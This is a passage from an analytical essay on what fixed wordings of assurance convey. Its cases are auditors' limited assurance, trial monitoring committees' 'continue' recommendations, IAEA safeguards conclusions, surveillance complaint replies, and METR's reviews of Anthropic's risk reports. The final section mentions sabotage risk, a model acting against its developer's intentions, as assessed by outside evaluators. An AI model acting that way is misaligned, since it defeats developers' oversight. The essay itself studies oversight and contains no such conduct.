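The level of assurance did affect how reliable they found management's report as a whole. They trusted the report more with limited assurance than with reasonable assurance if the company had controlled its emissions well, and less if it had controlled them badly. Sheldon suggests that this may be because a limited-assurance report makes clear that management could have sought a higher level. This result comes from a supplementary analysis and needs replication, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that readers simply trust a report more when the auditor has done more work.

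### What makes the phrase worth anything?

Ceres, a US nonprofit that works with investors on sustainability, has argued that limited assurance is of little value to investors and "may convey a false sense of comfort" (quoted by Bhaskar and colleagues). Professional bodies largely accept that readers misunderstand limited assurance, but propose to educate readers rather than abandon it. Two British accounting bodies, ACCA and ICAEW, made this case to the UK's Financial Reporting Council in 2024.

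The standards already require every limited-assurance report to warn that it provides substantially less assurance than a reasonable-assurance engagement would have. The students in the 2025 experiment read a warning of this kind and were still more confident than the auditors, so warnings alone are unlikely to solve the problem. A better defence of limited assurance is that it is fast and cheap. Deloitte signed its review of DHL Group's half-year accounts five weeks after the period ended, and many investors would rather have a light check in August than a full one months later. This defence works well for accounts that also get an annual audit, but much less well for emissions figures that nobody checks more thoroughly.

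The phrase is most useful when readers can find out what work the reviewer did. The standards are public, so anyone can look up the minimum work required. The reviewer also has to summarise the work in the report, and the IAASB expects more detail for limited assurance than for reasonable assurance, which may include a list of usual procedures that the reviewer did not carry out. This summary is more useful than the conclusion for estimating how likely the review was to detect a problem if there was one.

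Standard wording also makes exceptions easy to spot, because a reader who has seen a hundred identical conclusions will notice an "except for". But auditors may start copying the rest of the report too. IAASB (2025) staff considered this risk when preparing model reports for sustainability assurance, and left some sections incomplete because boilerplate text would be less relevant to users.

Somebody also has to be able to catch a reviewer who signs without doing the work. Under ISAE 3000, the reviewer must keep a file from which an experienced outsider could reconstruct the work and the reasons for the conclusion. The file must also show how the reviewer dealt with any evidence that contradicted the conclusion. In the United States, the PCAOB annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspects smaller ones at least every three years. An evaluator of AI companies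 would not become subject to these file rules or inspections by using the auditors' phrase.

Legal liability gives weaker support to negative assurance than to an audit opinion. When a US company sells securities, investors can sue its auditor over a false audit opinion in the sale documents without proving that the auditor meant to deceive them. An SEC rule exempts reports on reviews of interim accounts from this liability, although an auditor who knowingly signs a false report can still face a fraud claim. Auditors seem well aware that they risk less with limited assurance. In an experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues, auditors rated the auditor's legal and reputational risk at about 5.4 out of 11 for limited assurance and 6.6 for reasonable assurance.

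The standards also let the company under review choose and pay its reviewer. The pollution auditors in Gujarat reported far more honestly once researchers ended that arrangement and rechecked their readings. PCAOB inspections resemble those rechecks, but auditors of company accounts still depend on their clients for fees.

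## What does a trial monitoring committee reveal by saying "continue unchanged"?

A clinical trial's sponsor usually chooses and pays the committee that monitors the trial, much as a company chooses and pays its auditor. But an auditor has to summarise the work and explain any exception, while a data monitoring committee can send the sponsor a single line saying that the trial should continue. The information in that line depends on what would have made the committee send a different one.

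Most major trials now have a monitoring committee. *Assessing the legal duty to use or disclose interim data* (Eckstein, 2019) cites a review of trials published in six leading medical journals in 2014, which found that about 81% probably had one.

### Who sees what, and why the results stay secret

FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) describes a meeting in two parts. In the open session, which the sponsor, the investigators and FDA staff may attend, the committee discusses matters such as recruitment and late data, using figures that pool all the patients. In the closed session, only the committee and the statistician who prepared the analysis see the results by treatment arm. The committee then sends its recommendation to the sponsor, or to a steering committee that runs the trial. It generally keeps the minutes of the closed session to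 itself until the trial is over.

According to *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, investigators or funders typically monitored the results of early trials themselves, and often many people knew how a trial was going.

Monitoring committees keep interim results secret partly because early results are unstable. FDA warns that a trial of an ineffective product has a substantial chance of showing a "significant" benefit at one of several early looks. Secrecy also lets the sponsor change the trial without suspicion, for example when another study suggests measuring a different outcome. If the sponsor had seen the interim results, nobody could tell whether it chose the new outcome because its drug was ahead on it. FDA also worries that people who know the results could reveal them through facial expressions or body language.

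Interim results can also leak directly. In the Light Study of Contrave, an anti-obesity drug, a small team at the sponsor received interim results in confidence so that the company could apply for FDA approval. The results suggested a remarkable benefit for the heart, and according to Eckstein, they leaked to more than 100 people.

Some committees withhold interim results even from regulators. During RECOVERY, a large trial of Covid-19 treatments, the British medicines regulator asked the committee several times either to suspend recruitment or to hand over data on deaths by treatment arm. In *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*, the committee defends withholding such data. It argues that regulators judge the final results more objectively if they have not seen the interim ones, and that seeing only part of the data might lead them to close an arm too early.

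A single number can reveal how a trial is going. *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board* describes a funder that wanted to know a trial's conditional power before paying for more of it. Conditional power is the chance that the trial will end with a significant result, given the results so far and an assumption about the remaining data. The committee refused because the answer would have shown how the arms compared.

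Some committees are allowed to share more than these examples suggest. In *Survey of professional views on sharing interim results*, about half of the 207 people who answered the question had worked on a trial whose charter (the committee's written rules) explicitly allowed the committee to share some interim information. The most common item was the combined event rate across all arms. A reader therefore can't assume that the committee told the sponsor only to "continue".

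### A Norwegian trial of stopping antibiotics

Hospitals often give antibiotics to patients with a respiratory infection, even when a test then finds a virus. ATHENIAN, a trial at ten Norwegian hospitals, is testing whether doctors can safely stop the antibiotics in these patients. The researchers randomly assign patients to stop antibiotics or to continue them at the doctor's discretion. They compare how many in each group are alive and better after five days without having needed antibiotics again. By 19 March 2026 they had enrolled 248 of a planned 400 patients.

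In the ATHENIAN trial, doctors and patients know who has stopped antibiotics, so only the comparison between the two groups is secret. Two clinicians and a statistician, all independent of the sponsor, compare the groups after 40, 100 and 200 patients. *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)* (Hovind, Berdal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the steering committee learns only whether the three recommend continuing or stopping the trial. They recommended continuing in May 2023 and again in October 2025.

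The monitoring committee may recommend stopping the trial if there is a safety concern, if the difference between the groups passes a preset threshold, or if too few patients are joining. Hovind and colleagues do not give the threshold, which is in the committee's charter.

Even so, a rough calculation shows that the two recommendations could not rule out a worrying difference. The researchers expect 90% of patients in both groups to do well, and designed the trial to rule out a shortfall of 10 percentage points. Suppose stopping antibiotics lowers the figure to 80%. With 50 patients in each group, the expected difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of a difference due to chance. If the charter requires a difference of three standard errors, the October 2025 review had about a 6% chance of detecting the shortfall. If it requires two, the chance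 was about 28%. The committee could still have acted on a cluster of deaths before the difference reached either threshold.

### How the same sentence can be good or bad news

A committee that tests the results more than once is more likely to mistake chance for a real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when z, the difference between the arms in standard errors, is at least 1.96 in either direction. This happens 5% of the time when a drug does nothing. If a committee applied the same test halfway through and again at the end, it would wrongly find an effect in about 8% of trials of such a drug.

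To prevent this, statisticians set a stopping boundary, a stricter threshold for early looks. With one early look at half the data, the widely used O'Brien-Fleming boundary is z = 2.80, and the final threshold rises only from 1.96 to 1.98.

Suppose that a trial has 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant final result if the drug works as well as its makers hope. The chance that the committee says "continue" at the halfway look follows in a few steps:

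1. To have 80% power, the trial must be large enough for z to average about 2.80 at the end. (It is a coincidence that this equals the boundary.)
2. The average z grows with the square root of the amount of data, so halfway through it is 2.80 × √0.5, or 1.98.
3. Chance spreads z around this average with a standard deviation of 1. It therefore reaches the boundary 21% of the time, and the committee says "continue" the other 79%.
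4. If the drug does nothing, z averages zero and reaches the boundary only 0.3% of the time. The committee then says "continue" 99.7% of the time.

In this trial, "continue" is mildly bad news about the drug. If the drug worked as hoped, the trial had about a one-in-five chance of stopping early, and it did not stop. By Bayes' rule, a reader who thought the drug was equally likely to work as hoped or do nothing should lower the chance that it works from 50% to 44%.

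Many trials also stop for futility, when the results so far make success unlikely. Suppose the committee also stops the trial if z is below zero, which means that patients on the drug are doing worse than the others. This would end the trial half the time if the drug does nothing, but only about 2% of the time if it works. The chance of "continue" is now 77% if the drug works and 50% if it does nothing, so the same sentence should raise the reader's estimate of the chance that the drug works from 50% to 61%.

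| When the committee stops the trial | "Continue" if the drug works as hoped | "Continue" if it works half as well | "Continue" if it does nothing | Chance that it works, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z is at least 2.80 | 79% | 96% | 99.7% | 44% |
| z is at least 2.80 or below 0 | 77% | 80% | 50% | 61% |
| z is below 0 | 98% | 84% | 50% | 66% |

The last column compares only a drug that works as hoped with one that does nothing. Real drugs often fall in between. Under the middle rule, a half-effective drug is more likely to get a "continue" than either of those two.

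A reader who does not know the rule learns almost nothing. If the first two rules in the table seem equally likely, their effects nearly cancel out, and the chance that the drug works rises only from 50% to 51%.

Real trials differ in this way. According to *Efficacy of Ronopterin (VAS203)*, the plan for a trial in patients with brain injuries, the committee can stop the trial for futility at its main interim analysis, but will not stop it even if the drug is already ahead. "Continue" is therefore good news, as in the last row. The committee can also recommend adding patients, so "continue unchanged" also means that it did not recommend this.

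How much "continue" reveals also depends on when the committee looks at the data. In Bangladesh, researchers tested whether cleaning newborns' umbilical cords with an antiseptic saved lives. *Impact of 4.0% chlorhexidine cleansing of the umbilical cord* reports that the committee had agreed O'Brien-Fleming-type boundaries for benefit and looked at the results after 31% and 70% of the expected sample. It recommended continuing both times. At the first look, such a boundary is typically about z = 3.8. In a trial with 80% power, even a treatment that works as well as hoped would get a "continue" at that look about 99% of the time, so the recommendation reveals almost nothing. At the second look, the same treatment would get a "continue" only a little over half the time, so the recommendation is clearly discouraging.

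A recommendation to continue also does not show how close the trial came to stopping. *Genomically matched therapy in advanced solid tumors* reports on a trial that would stop if its conditional power fell to 5%. The figure was 88.7% when the committee advised the researchers to proceed, but the committee could have given the same recommendation at 6%. The high figure seems to have depended heavily on the trial's original assumptions. Only 7.1% of patients on matched therapy had responded, compared with an assumed 5% on standard care.

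### Hidden rules and committees that depart from them

A reader who wants to interpret "continue" therefore needs the stopping rules, which are often hard to get. For *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (2025), Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues asked for the charters of 18 published Covid-19 trials and received four. Further requests, a search of court records and some lucky finds in published papers brought the total to 13. The sample is too small and irregular to show what is typical, but it shows how much charters vary.

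Two of the 13 committees had a narrow role, mainly monitoring safety, so outsiders could learn little from either one's "continue" about whether the treatment worked. Another committee could see only masked results, which don't show which arm received the treatment, and its charter gave it no way to ask for more. It could have noticed that one arm was doing worse without knowing whether that arm was getting the treatment. FDA's 2006 guidance recommends that committees have access to the actual treatment assignments.

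FDA describes stopping boundaries, even published ones, as guidelines. It says that a committee will usually recommend stopping when the results cross one, but does not have to. The committee might recommend continuing if, for example, the benefit is clear but a safety question remains open. Committees also tend to need less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, so "continue" is somewhat more reassuring about safety than about effectiveness.

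The monitoring committee for a US trial of tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug, let the trial continue despite very strong evidence of benefit. The trial tested whether the drug could prevent the disease in women at high risk. By March 1995, 70 women on placebo had developed breast cancer, compared with 36 on tamoxifen. This difference had a z of roughly 3.3, which did not cross the trial's stopping boundary. By March 1997, tamoxifen had roughly halved the rate of invasive cancer, with a p-value of 0.000011, equivalent to a z of about 4.4. The committee still voted to continue because it wanted to learn more about long-term harms. It recommended stopping a year later.

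That decision disadvantaged women in the placebo group, because doctors could already prescribe tamoxifen. Eckstein thinks that many participants would have been less willing to stay in the trial if they had known the results. The committee had a serious reason to continue, since healthy women might take the drug for years, but outsiders could not tell that "continue" now meant that the drug worked and the committee was checking for harm.

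Some committees have this kind of discretion from the start. In the WOMAN trial of a drug for severe bleeding after childbirth, the committee would reveal results early only if it had proof beyond reasonable doubt of benefit or harm and expected the results to substantially change what doctors prescribe. *The effect of tranexamic acid on the risk of death and hysterectomy* states that no purely mathematical rule can define such proof, although it would generally require a difference of at least three standard errors. Such a committee could be sure that the drug worked and still say "continue" because it did not expect doctors to change what they prescribed.

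### Why regulators favour one line

FDA's 2024 draft guidance keeps the model sentence from its 2006 guidance, "continue as designed", changing only the word "study" to "trial". In mid-2026 FDA still listed the 2024 version as a draft that was not in effect, so the 2006 version remained the official advice.

Both documents allow a little more detail when the committee wants a change, since the sponsor needs a reason to act. But they suggest procedures to prevent bias, such as limiting the committee's written reports to data the sponsor can generally see anyway.

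Using the same sentence every time keeps a committee from accidentally hinting at the results. If it wrote "continue, and the results look encouraging" whenever it could, the sponsor would infer from a plain "continue" that the results were not encouraging. The sponsor still learns something from the standard sentence, because the committee will say something else if it wants the trial to change or stop.

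Four drug companies jointly studied whether a class of diabetes drugs causes a rare thyroid cancer, and their data monitoring committee used a form with standard wording. *A joint industry‐sponsored data monitoring committee model* (Major‐Pedersen, McCullen and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the form, which the committee's chair signs after each closed session. The options are "continue unaltered", "continue with modifications" and an early report to the FDA. The committee chose the first option after all five of its annual meetings.

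The companies also agreed in advance that if a safety problem arose, the chair would name the concern and tell them all that the committee had identified it "for one or more" of the drugs. The company responsible would hear separately, and its competitors would learn of the danger without learning whose drug had caused it. Company staff and committee members wrote this account, and the committee had not yet needed the warning, so nobody knows how well it would work. Still, the agreement shows that a committee can prepare a warning that protects a secret.

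### "Continue" in a press release

FDA's model sentence is addressed to the sponsor, but companies also announce these recommendations to investors. NewLink Genetics did so twice during a 722-patient trial of a pancreatic cancer vaccine. According to Eckstein, the committee could stop the trial at each review if vaccinated patients were living longer by a required margin, and otherwise the trial was to continue. Under this kind of rule, described in the first row of the table, "continue" is mildly bad news.

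After the first review, NewLink told investors that continuing was an "anticipated outcome". This was accurate, because "continue" was the likely result whether or not the vaccine worked. After the second review, it acknowledged that the results did not yet justify seeking approval, but again signalled that it expected success. In May 2016 it reported that the trial had failed. Patients in the vaccine group had survived about three months less than the others.

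The trial's thresholds allow a rough estimate of what investors could have inferred. Suppose the trial had 80% power and the two reviews came after about half and three-quarters of the planned number of deaths. A vaccine that worked as hoped would have received two "continue" recommendations a little under half the time, and a useless one about 99% of the time. An investor who initially gave the vaccine a 50% chance of working should have lowered that to just under a third after both recommendations.

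Investors sued NewLink, alleging fraudulent misstatements. Like investors, NewLink's managers were not supposed to know the interim results, and the FDA lists protection from securities problems as one advantage of keeping a sponsor blind. But the managers did not need those results to explain what "continue" meant under their own stopping rules. The law may do little to make companies reveal more about interim results. Eckstein searched for US cases about duties to use or disclose them and found that courts had mostly deferred to the practice of keeping them secret.

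Companies still publicise these recommendations, as one did for the ovarian cancer trial of IMNN-001 in September 2026. Readers who do not know that trial's stopping rules cannot tell whether "continue" was good news.

### How a committee corrected AstraZeneca

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had shown 79% efficacy in a trial run mainly in the United States, meaning that the rate of symptomatic illness was 79% lower in the vaccine group than in the placebo group. According to BioSpace's *U.S. Officials*, the analysis covered 32,449 participants and 141 cases. IFLScience noted that the press release also cited the trial's monitoring board as saying it had found no safety concerns.

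The board objected to the efficacy figure that same evening, telling the company and two US government agencies that the announcement might have relied on outdated information. One of the agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), made the concern public in what WKAR's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Trial Data Questioned By Safety Board* (2021) called "an unusual post-midnight statement". NIAID urged AstraZeneca to work with the board and publish up-to-date figures quickly, and CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data* reports that the company agreed.

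The official statement said, cautiously, that the announcement "may have provided an incomplete view of the efficacy data", and, as Gale (2021) reported, NIAID did not elaborate. Readers learned not to rely on the 79% figure, but not what the right figure was. They got a number only because the board's letter reached the press. According to ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021), the board put the efficacy at 69% to 74%. Later that week, AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76%.

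The correction was quick partly because the board did not depend on the company to publish it. WKAR describes the board as an independent group within NIAID, so it could report to a public agency that was free to speak. The board also had little secrecy left to protect on this point, since AstraZeneca had already announced an interim result.

Other committees may have no such outlet. Only two of the 13 charters that Eckstein and colleagues collected explain what happens if the committee and the people running the trial disagree. One provides for an outside arbitrator. The other allows the committee to disband over irreconcilable differences, but bars its members from making public what they recommended or what the sponsor decided.

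## What do official bodies with access to secrets say when they may say almost nothing?

A trial committee normally has to keep its secret only until the trial ends, but official overseers of nuclear sites, police files and intelligence agencies may have to keep theirs for decades. These overseers make two kinds of statement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, publishes conclusions that change with what its inspectors find. Bodies that handle complaints about surveillance tend to send a fixed or nearly fixed reply.

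The designs differ mainly because the secrets must be kept from different people. Iran already knows what inspectors see at its sites, so the IAEA can publish a conclusion about Iran without telling it anything new. But someone who asks whether an intelligence agency is reading their email may be the person the agency wants to hide the answer from.

### The IAEA's yearly statement

Most countries without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which they declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. Many also have an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. In its annual Safeguards Statement, the agency draws a narrower or broader conclusion about these countries, depending on how much it could check.

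The narrower conclusion requires inspectors to find no indication that a country has diverted declared material from peaceful use. The broader one also requires them to find "no indications of undeclared nuclear material and activities" (IAEA, 2025). The table gives the IAEA's figures for 2024, when it carried out more than 3,000 on-site checks.

| Countries with safeguards in 2024 | Number | Conclusion |
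|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | "All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation unfinished | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | The particular items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
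| China, France, Russia, the UK and the US | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreements allow |
| Countries with an outdated small quantities protocol | 15 | None |

The totals barely changed in the statement for 2025. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 countries and was still evaluating another 63 that have both agreements.

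Both conclusions are worded positively, although they rest on inspectors having found nothing wrong. An auditor may draw a positive conclusion on that basis only after the fuller work required for reasonable assurance. Similarly, the IAEA draws the broader conclusion only where an additional protocol lets it look beyond declared sites. The narrower conclusion gives very little assurance about secret sites. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the agency regularly found Iraq's declared material in order while Iraq was secretly working on a bomb, and governments created the additional protocol largely in response.

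The 15 countries without a conclusion signed an early version of a protocol meant for countries with little or no nuclear material, and they are not under suspicion. The IAEA explains that this version suspends both the country's duty to report all its material and the agency's right to inspect. The agency could truthfully write every year that it had seen no problem in these countries. It was right to stop drawing conclusions about them instead, because it has almost no chance of detecting a problem there.

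The agency can also switch from the broader conclusion to the narrower one without blaming anybody. It did so for Ukraine in 2025 because the war prevented it from verifying some material Ukraine had declared. The European Union noted that inspectors had found nothing in Ukraine to suggest a proliferation concern.

### Losing sight of Iran's uranium

Iran has a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no additional protocol in force, and it is not one of the 15 countries with an outdated protocol. So for 2024, the IAEA must have concluded that Iran's declared material was still in peaceful use. On 12 June 2025, the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, found Iran in breach of that agreement. The two findings are compatible because the Board's complaint was mainly about undeclared material at undeclared places.

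Iran blurred this distinction in a note on the report behind the Board's decision. Its Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna argued that the absence of any evidence of diversion to military purposes "reaffirms the peaceful nature" of its programme. The IAEA's director general had told the Board that the agency would not be "in a position to provide assurance" that the programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped to resolve the open questions.

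Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the day after the Board's vote, the United States followed on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. In January 2026, the agency warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that no declared material had gone missing.

By June the warning had become a finding, which the IAEA's director general reported to the Board in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" at Iran's declared facilities, except the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which inspectors had visited that same week. It could not give the size of Iran's uranium stockpile or say where it was. A year earlier, it had put Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60%, close to weapons grade, at 440.9 kilograms and had verified all but 8 kilograms of that.

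The yearly statement changed accordingly. For 2025, the agency "could not draw any safeguards conclusion" about material previously declared at key Iranian facilities, including the highly enriched uranium, according to *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) by the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna.

The IAEA uses one wording when it finds a breach and another, "cannot verify", when it is unable to check, and it explains which applies. "Cannot verify" is neither an accusation nor a statement that all is well, and it is clearer than what readers can learn from a warrant canary.

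The director general also reports that the agency has lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of counts, seals and camera footage that lets inspectors start each visit where the last one ended. If Iran readmitted them, they would have to work out again how much uranium there is, and it would be hard to tell whether the bombing had caused any shortfall. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says the stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% probably survived the strikes of June 2025.

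The gap gives some reason to suspect Iran because, by the logic of Grossman and Milgrom, a country that could easily prove its innocence would do so. Satellite pictures add a little to that suspicion, since they showed the agency regular vehicle traffic around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium. But Iran may have another motive for withholding the uranium's location, which is that disclosing it would show attackers where to strike. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In September it was still calling the demand for routine inspections "irrational", according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), a report by the Iranian state outlet PressTV.

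That excuse is weaker for the 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks left untouched. The IAEA's June 2026 report records access only to Bushehr. This lack of access is a bad sign, though probably not as bad as it would be in a country that had not been bombed.

### Neither confirm nor deny

Surveillance agencies usually follow a policy of "neither confirm nor deny", refusing to say whether they are watching a particular person. They refuse even when they are not watching the person, because otherwise a refusal would reveal that they are.

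Suppose 1,000 people ask an agency whether it is watching them, and it is watching 10. If it truthfully tells the other 990 "no" and refuses to answer the 10, each refusal amounts to a "yes". Refusing to answer a few of the 990 as well hardly helps. If the agency says "no" to 95% of them, about 50 get a refusal along with the 10 targets, so anyone who gets one has about a 17% chance of being a target. That chance stays at 1% only if all 1,000 people get the same answer.

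The drawback is that the 990 who could truthfully have been reassured never will be. The policy also has to begin before there is anything to hide, or the first refusal will look like a "yes", as Google's did to many readers in 2025.

A complaints body can accidentally breach secrecy by giving reasons for its decisions. When Parliament debated the law that set up the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance in Britain, a minister warned that if the tribunal gave reasons to everybody, a person could complain "merely to discover whether he had been under surveillance". The government later used this argument against a large group of claimants in the tribunal case *Human Rights Watch & Ors v SoS*, submitting that the core purpose of their claims was to find out how much the agencies knew.

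### The British tribunal's two answers

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed Apple's notice in 2026. When it finishes an ordinary complaint, the law allows it to tell the complainant only that it has made a determination in their favour or that "no determination has been made in his favour".

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Possible complaint outcomes* explains that the second answer can mean either that no relevant body did anything to the complainant that falls within the tribunal's jurisdiction, or that there was some official activity and it was lawful. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this in *Kennedy v United Kingdom*, reasoning that complainants could get around "neither confirm nor deny" if the tribunal told them whether interception had taken place.

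In 2015 the government tried to add a third meaning. Abdel Hakim Belhadj, other members of two Libyan families and Amnesty International had complained that British agencies might have intercepted their confidential communications with lawyers. The government conceded that its rules for handling such material had been unlawful since January 2010. This created a problem for the government, because any claimant who won would learn that an agency had intercepted something.

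The government therefore argued that the tribunal should ordinarily answer "no determination" even after finding a breach, unless the breach was substantial and had significantly harmed the claimant. It gave the example of "Jihadi John", a militant who might learn that he was under surveillance only because of a procedural error. As a fallback, it suggested that the tribunal could rule for claimants on the basis that interception might have happened, without saying whether it had. The claimants' lawyer replied that answering "no determination" after finding a breach would in effect license the tribunal to lie.

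In *Belhadj & Others v the Security Service & Others* (2015), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal sided with the claimants on the meaning of "no determination". The judges accepted that it could mean either no interception or lawful interception. They wrote that if it could also mean unlawful interception, "that level of ambiguity" would put the validity of all the tribunal's decisions in doubt. They then ruled in favour of one claimant, Sami Al Saadi, over two documents. The tribunal's *Determination* records "no determination" for the other eight claimants.

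So the British reply depends on whether an agency broke the law, but not on whether it lawfully watched the person complaining. Suppose that 1,000 people complain, that agencies have lawfully watched 50 of them and unlawfully watched 5, and that the tribunal finds every breach. The 5 win, and the other 995 learn that nobody broke the law in their case, but their chance of having been watched falls only from 5.5% to 5.0%. Under the government's proposal, most or all of the 1,000 would have received the same letter, and those who got it would have learned little about whether they had been watched or whether an agency had broken the law.

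This sometimes means telling a real target about the surveillance. The judges accepted that as a consequence of the agency's own breach, but they kept the power to shorten or withhold their reasons, and Al Saadi got very little detail.

A "no determination" also depends on the tribunal's reading of the law. In March 2016 the tribunal gave that answer in a letter to Privacy International, a campaign group that had challenged hacking by the British intelligence agencies. As the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2023) recounts, the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the High Court could review the decision, and in January 2021 the High Court found for the group and declared that a warrant for such hacking must be sufficiently specific. The group could challenge the tribunal's legal reasoning, which the letter did not contain, because the tribunal had published it in an open judgment a month before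 sending the letter.

### "All necessary verifications"

European Union law sometimes allows an even emptier reply. Under Directive 2016/680, which governs personal data held by police forces and prosecutors, a country may sometimes refuse to let people see their own files. They can then ask the data protection authority to check the files on their behalf. Article 17 requires the authority to tell them "at least" that it has carried out "all necessary verifications" or a review, and that they have a right to go to court.

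The Belgian authorities denied a man a security clearance because he had taken part in demonstrations. He wanted to know what information the police held on him, but Belgian law let him ask only through a supervisory body. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the body replied only that it had carried out the necessary verifications. He could not tell whether it had found nothing, found accurate records or made the police delete false ones. He and a human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, went to court, but the first judges said they had no jurisdiction.

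On appeal, the Brussels court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required a remedy, and whether Article 17 was valid if it allowed so little information. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ligue des droits humains* (2023), also known by its case number, C-333/22, upheld the article but gave it more substance:

- When the authority tells a person that it has finished its check, it takes a legally binding decision, and the person must be able to challenge that decision in court.
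- The words "at least" set a minimum. National law must leave room for the authority to say more where the reasons for secrecy allow it.
- The court that hears the challenge must be able to examine the authority's grounds and evidence, even if the person cannot see them.

Somebody with a sensitive file may still get the same sentence as before. But a judge can now examine the basis for it, so an authority that sends it without doing the work risks being caught.

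### One letter for everybody

The United States uses the most complete fixed reply of the three. Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in October 2022, led to a Data Protection Review Court that reviews complaints about US intelligence agencies from people in approved countries, most of them European. The court tells every complainant that its review "either did not identify any covered violations" or ended in a determination "requiring appropriate remediation". It does not say which, and it neither confirms nor denies that any surveillance took place.

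| What the reviewers found | British tribunal | Belgian police-data body, minimum reply | US review court |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surveillance or no file | No determination | Verifications done | No violation, or one that we ordered put right |
| Lawful surveillance or lawful file | No determination | Verifications done | No violation, or one that we ordered put right |
| A breach of the law | Determination in the complainant's favour | Verifications done | No violation, or one that we ordered put right |

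The last row contains the ambiguity that the British judges refused to accept. The EU's General Court nevertheless upheld the wider arrangement on 3 September 2025, finding the US court independent and impartial, as HSF Kramer (2025) reports. That independence is a reason to expect an honest review, but it does not help complainants work out what the review found, because the letter they receive has a suppression rate of 100% under the earlier formula.

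Defenders of fixed replies can concede this and still say that the letter's purpose is to confirm that somebody independent has reviewed the complaint and could have put a breach right. The point about putting breaches right is sound. If the US court makes an agency delete data that it collected illegally, the complainant is better off even if they never find out. The British government made a similar argument in the Belhadj case, pointing out that the tribunal could order the destruction of documents and report breaches to the prime minister in private.

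The first half is weaker, because a body that never opened the file could send exactly the same letter. A complainant needs some other reason to believe that a review took place, such as a judge's power to inspect the file. The third requirement in C-333/22 is therefore more valuable than it may look, since it gives a reader some reason to believe the sentence even when its wording doesn't change.

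Secret remedies also leave some harm unrepaired, because a person who does not know about a breach cannot seek compensation for it or raise it in another case. The British judges considered this because several claimants were suing the government at the time, and interception of their lawyers' advice might have made those trials unfair.

An overseer that must send everyone the same letter could still publish yearly totals. If it reported 1,000 complaints and 20 breaches, each complainant would know that a typical case had about a 2% chance of involving a breach, and the public could see whether the agencies were getting better or worse. But if there were only three complaints a year, reporting one breach would nearly identify the person affected.

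Another possibility is to tell the complainant later. The US order requires officials to ask the agencies at least every five years whether they have declassified information about a review, and to inform the complainant if they have. It sets no deadline for declassification.

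## What do outside evaluators of AI companies attest about evidence they cannot publish?

The US review court sends every complainant the same letter because the answer to a complaint is itself secret. Outside evaluators of AI companies can usually say more, because the companies mainly want to protect details, such as how they train their models. Some evaluators may also publish a summary of what was redacted.

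METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In the risk reports, Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is low, and METR checks the argument against material the public cannot see. METR has generally agreed that the danger was low, but has become more critical of the evidence. In November 2026 it also published a separate study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

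### Four tests for a redaction

In 2025 Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models carried very little sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, and contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was low. METR had read the full report and a critique of it by another Anthropic team, and had asked the company questions in writing and on calls.

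Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the planned cuts, using four tests:

- **Scope:** how much the company cut, and what kind of information.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons the company gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether any cut affected METR's disagreements with the report.

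METR found Anthropic's cuts small and justified. The cuts covered matters such as how Anthropic filters its training data and how its models differ across generations. METR agreed that publishing these details could help competitors or people intent on misuse, and thought it would have done little for transparency. METR also confirmed that Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, which assures readers that the unmarked passages are complete. Only someone with both the full and published versions can confirm this.

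Materiality is the most useful of the four tests for a reader, because removing even a few words can hide the fact on which a conclusion depends. METR named two pieces of missing information that mattered to its assessment: an estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and details about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought both cuts appropriate, but readers were relying on a computing estimate that they could not see and METR could not directly verify.

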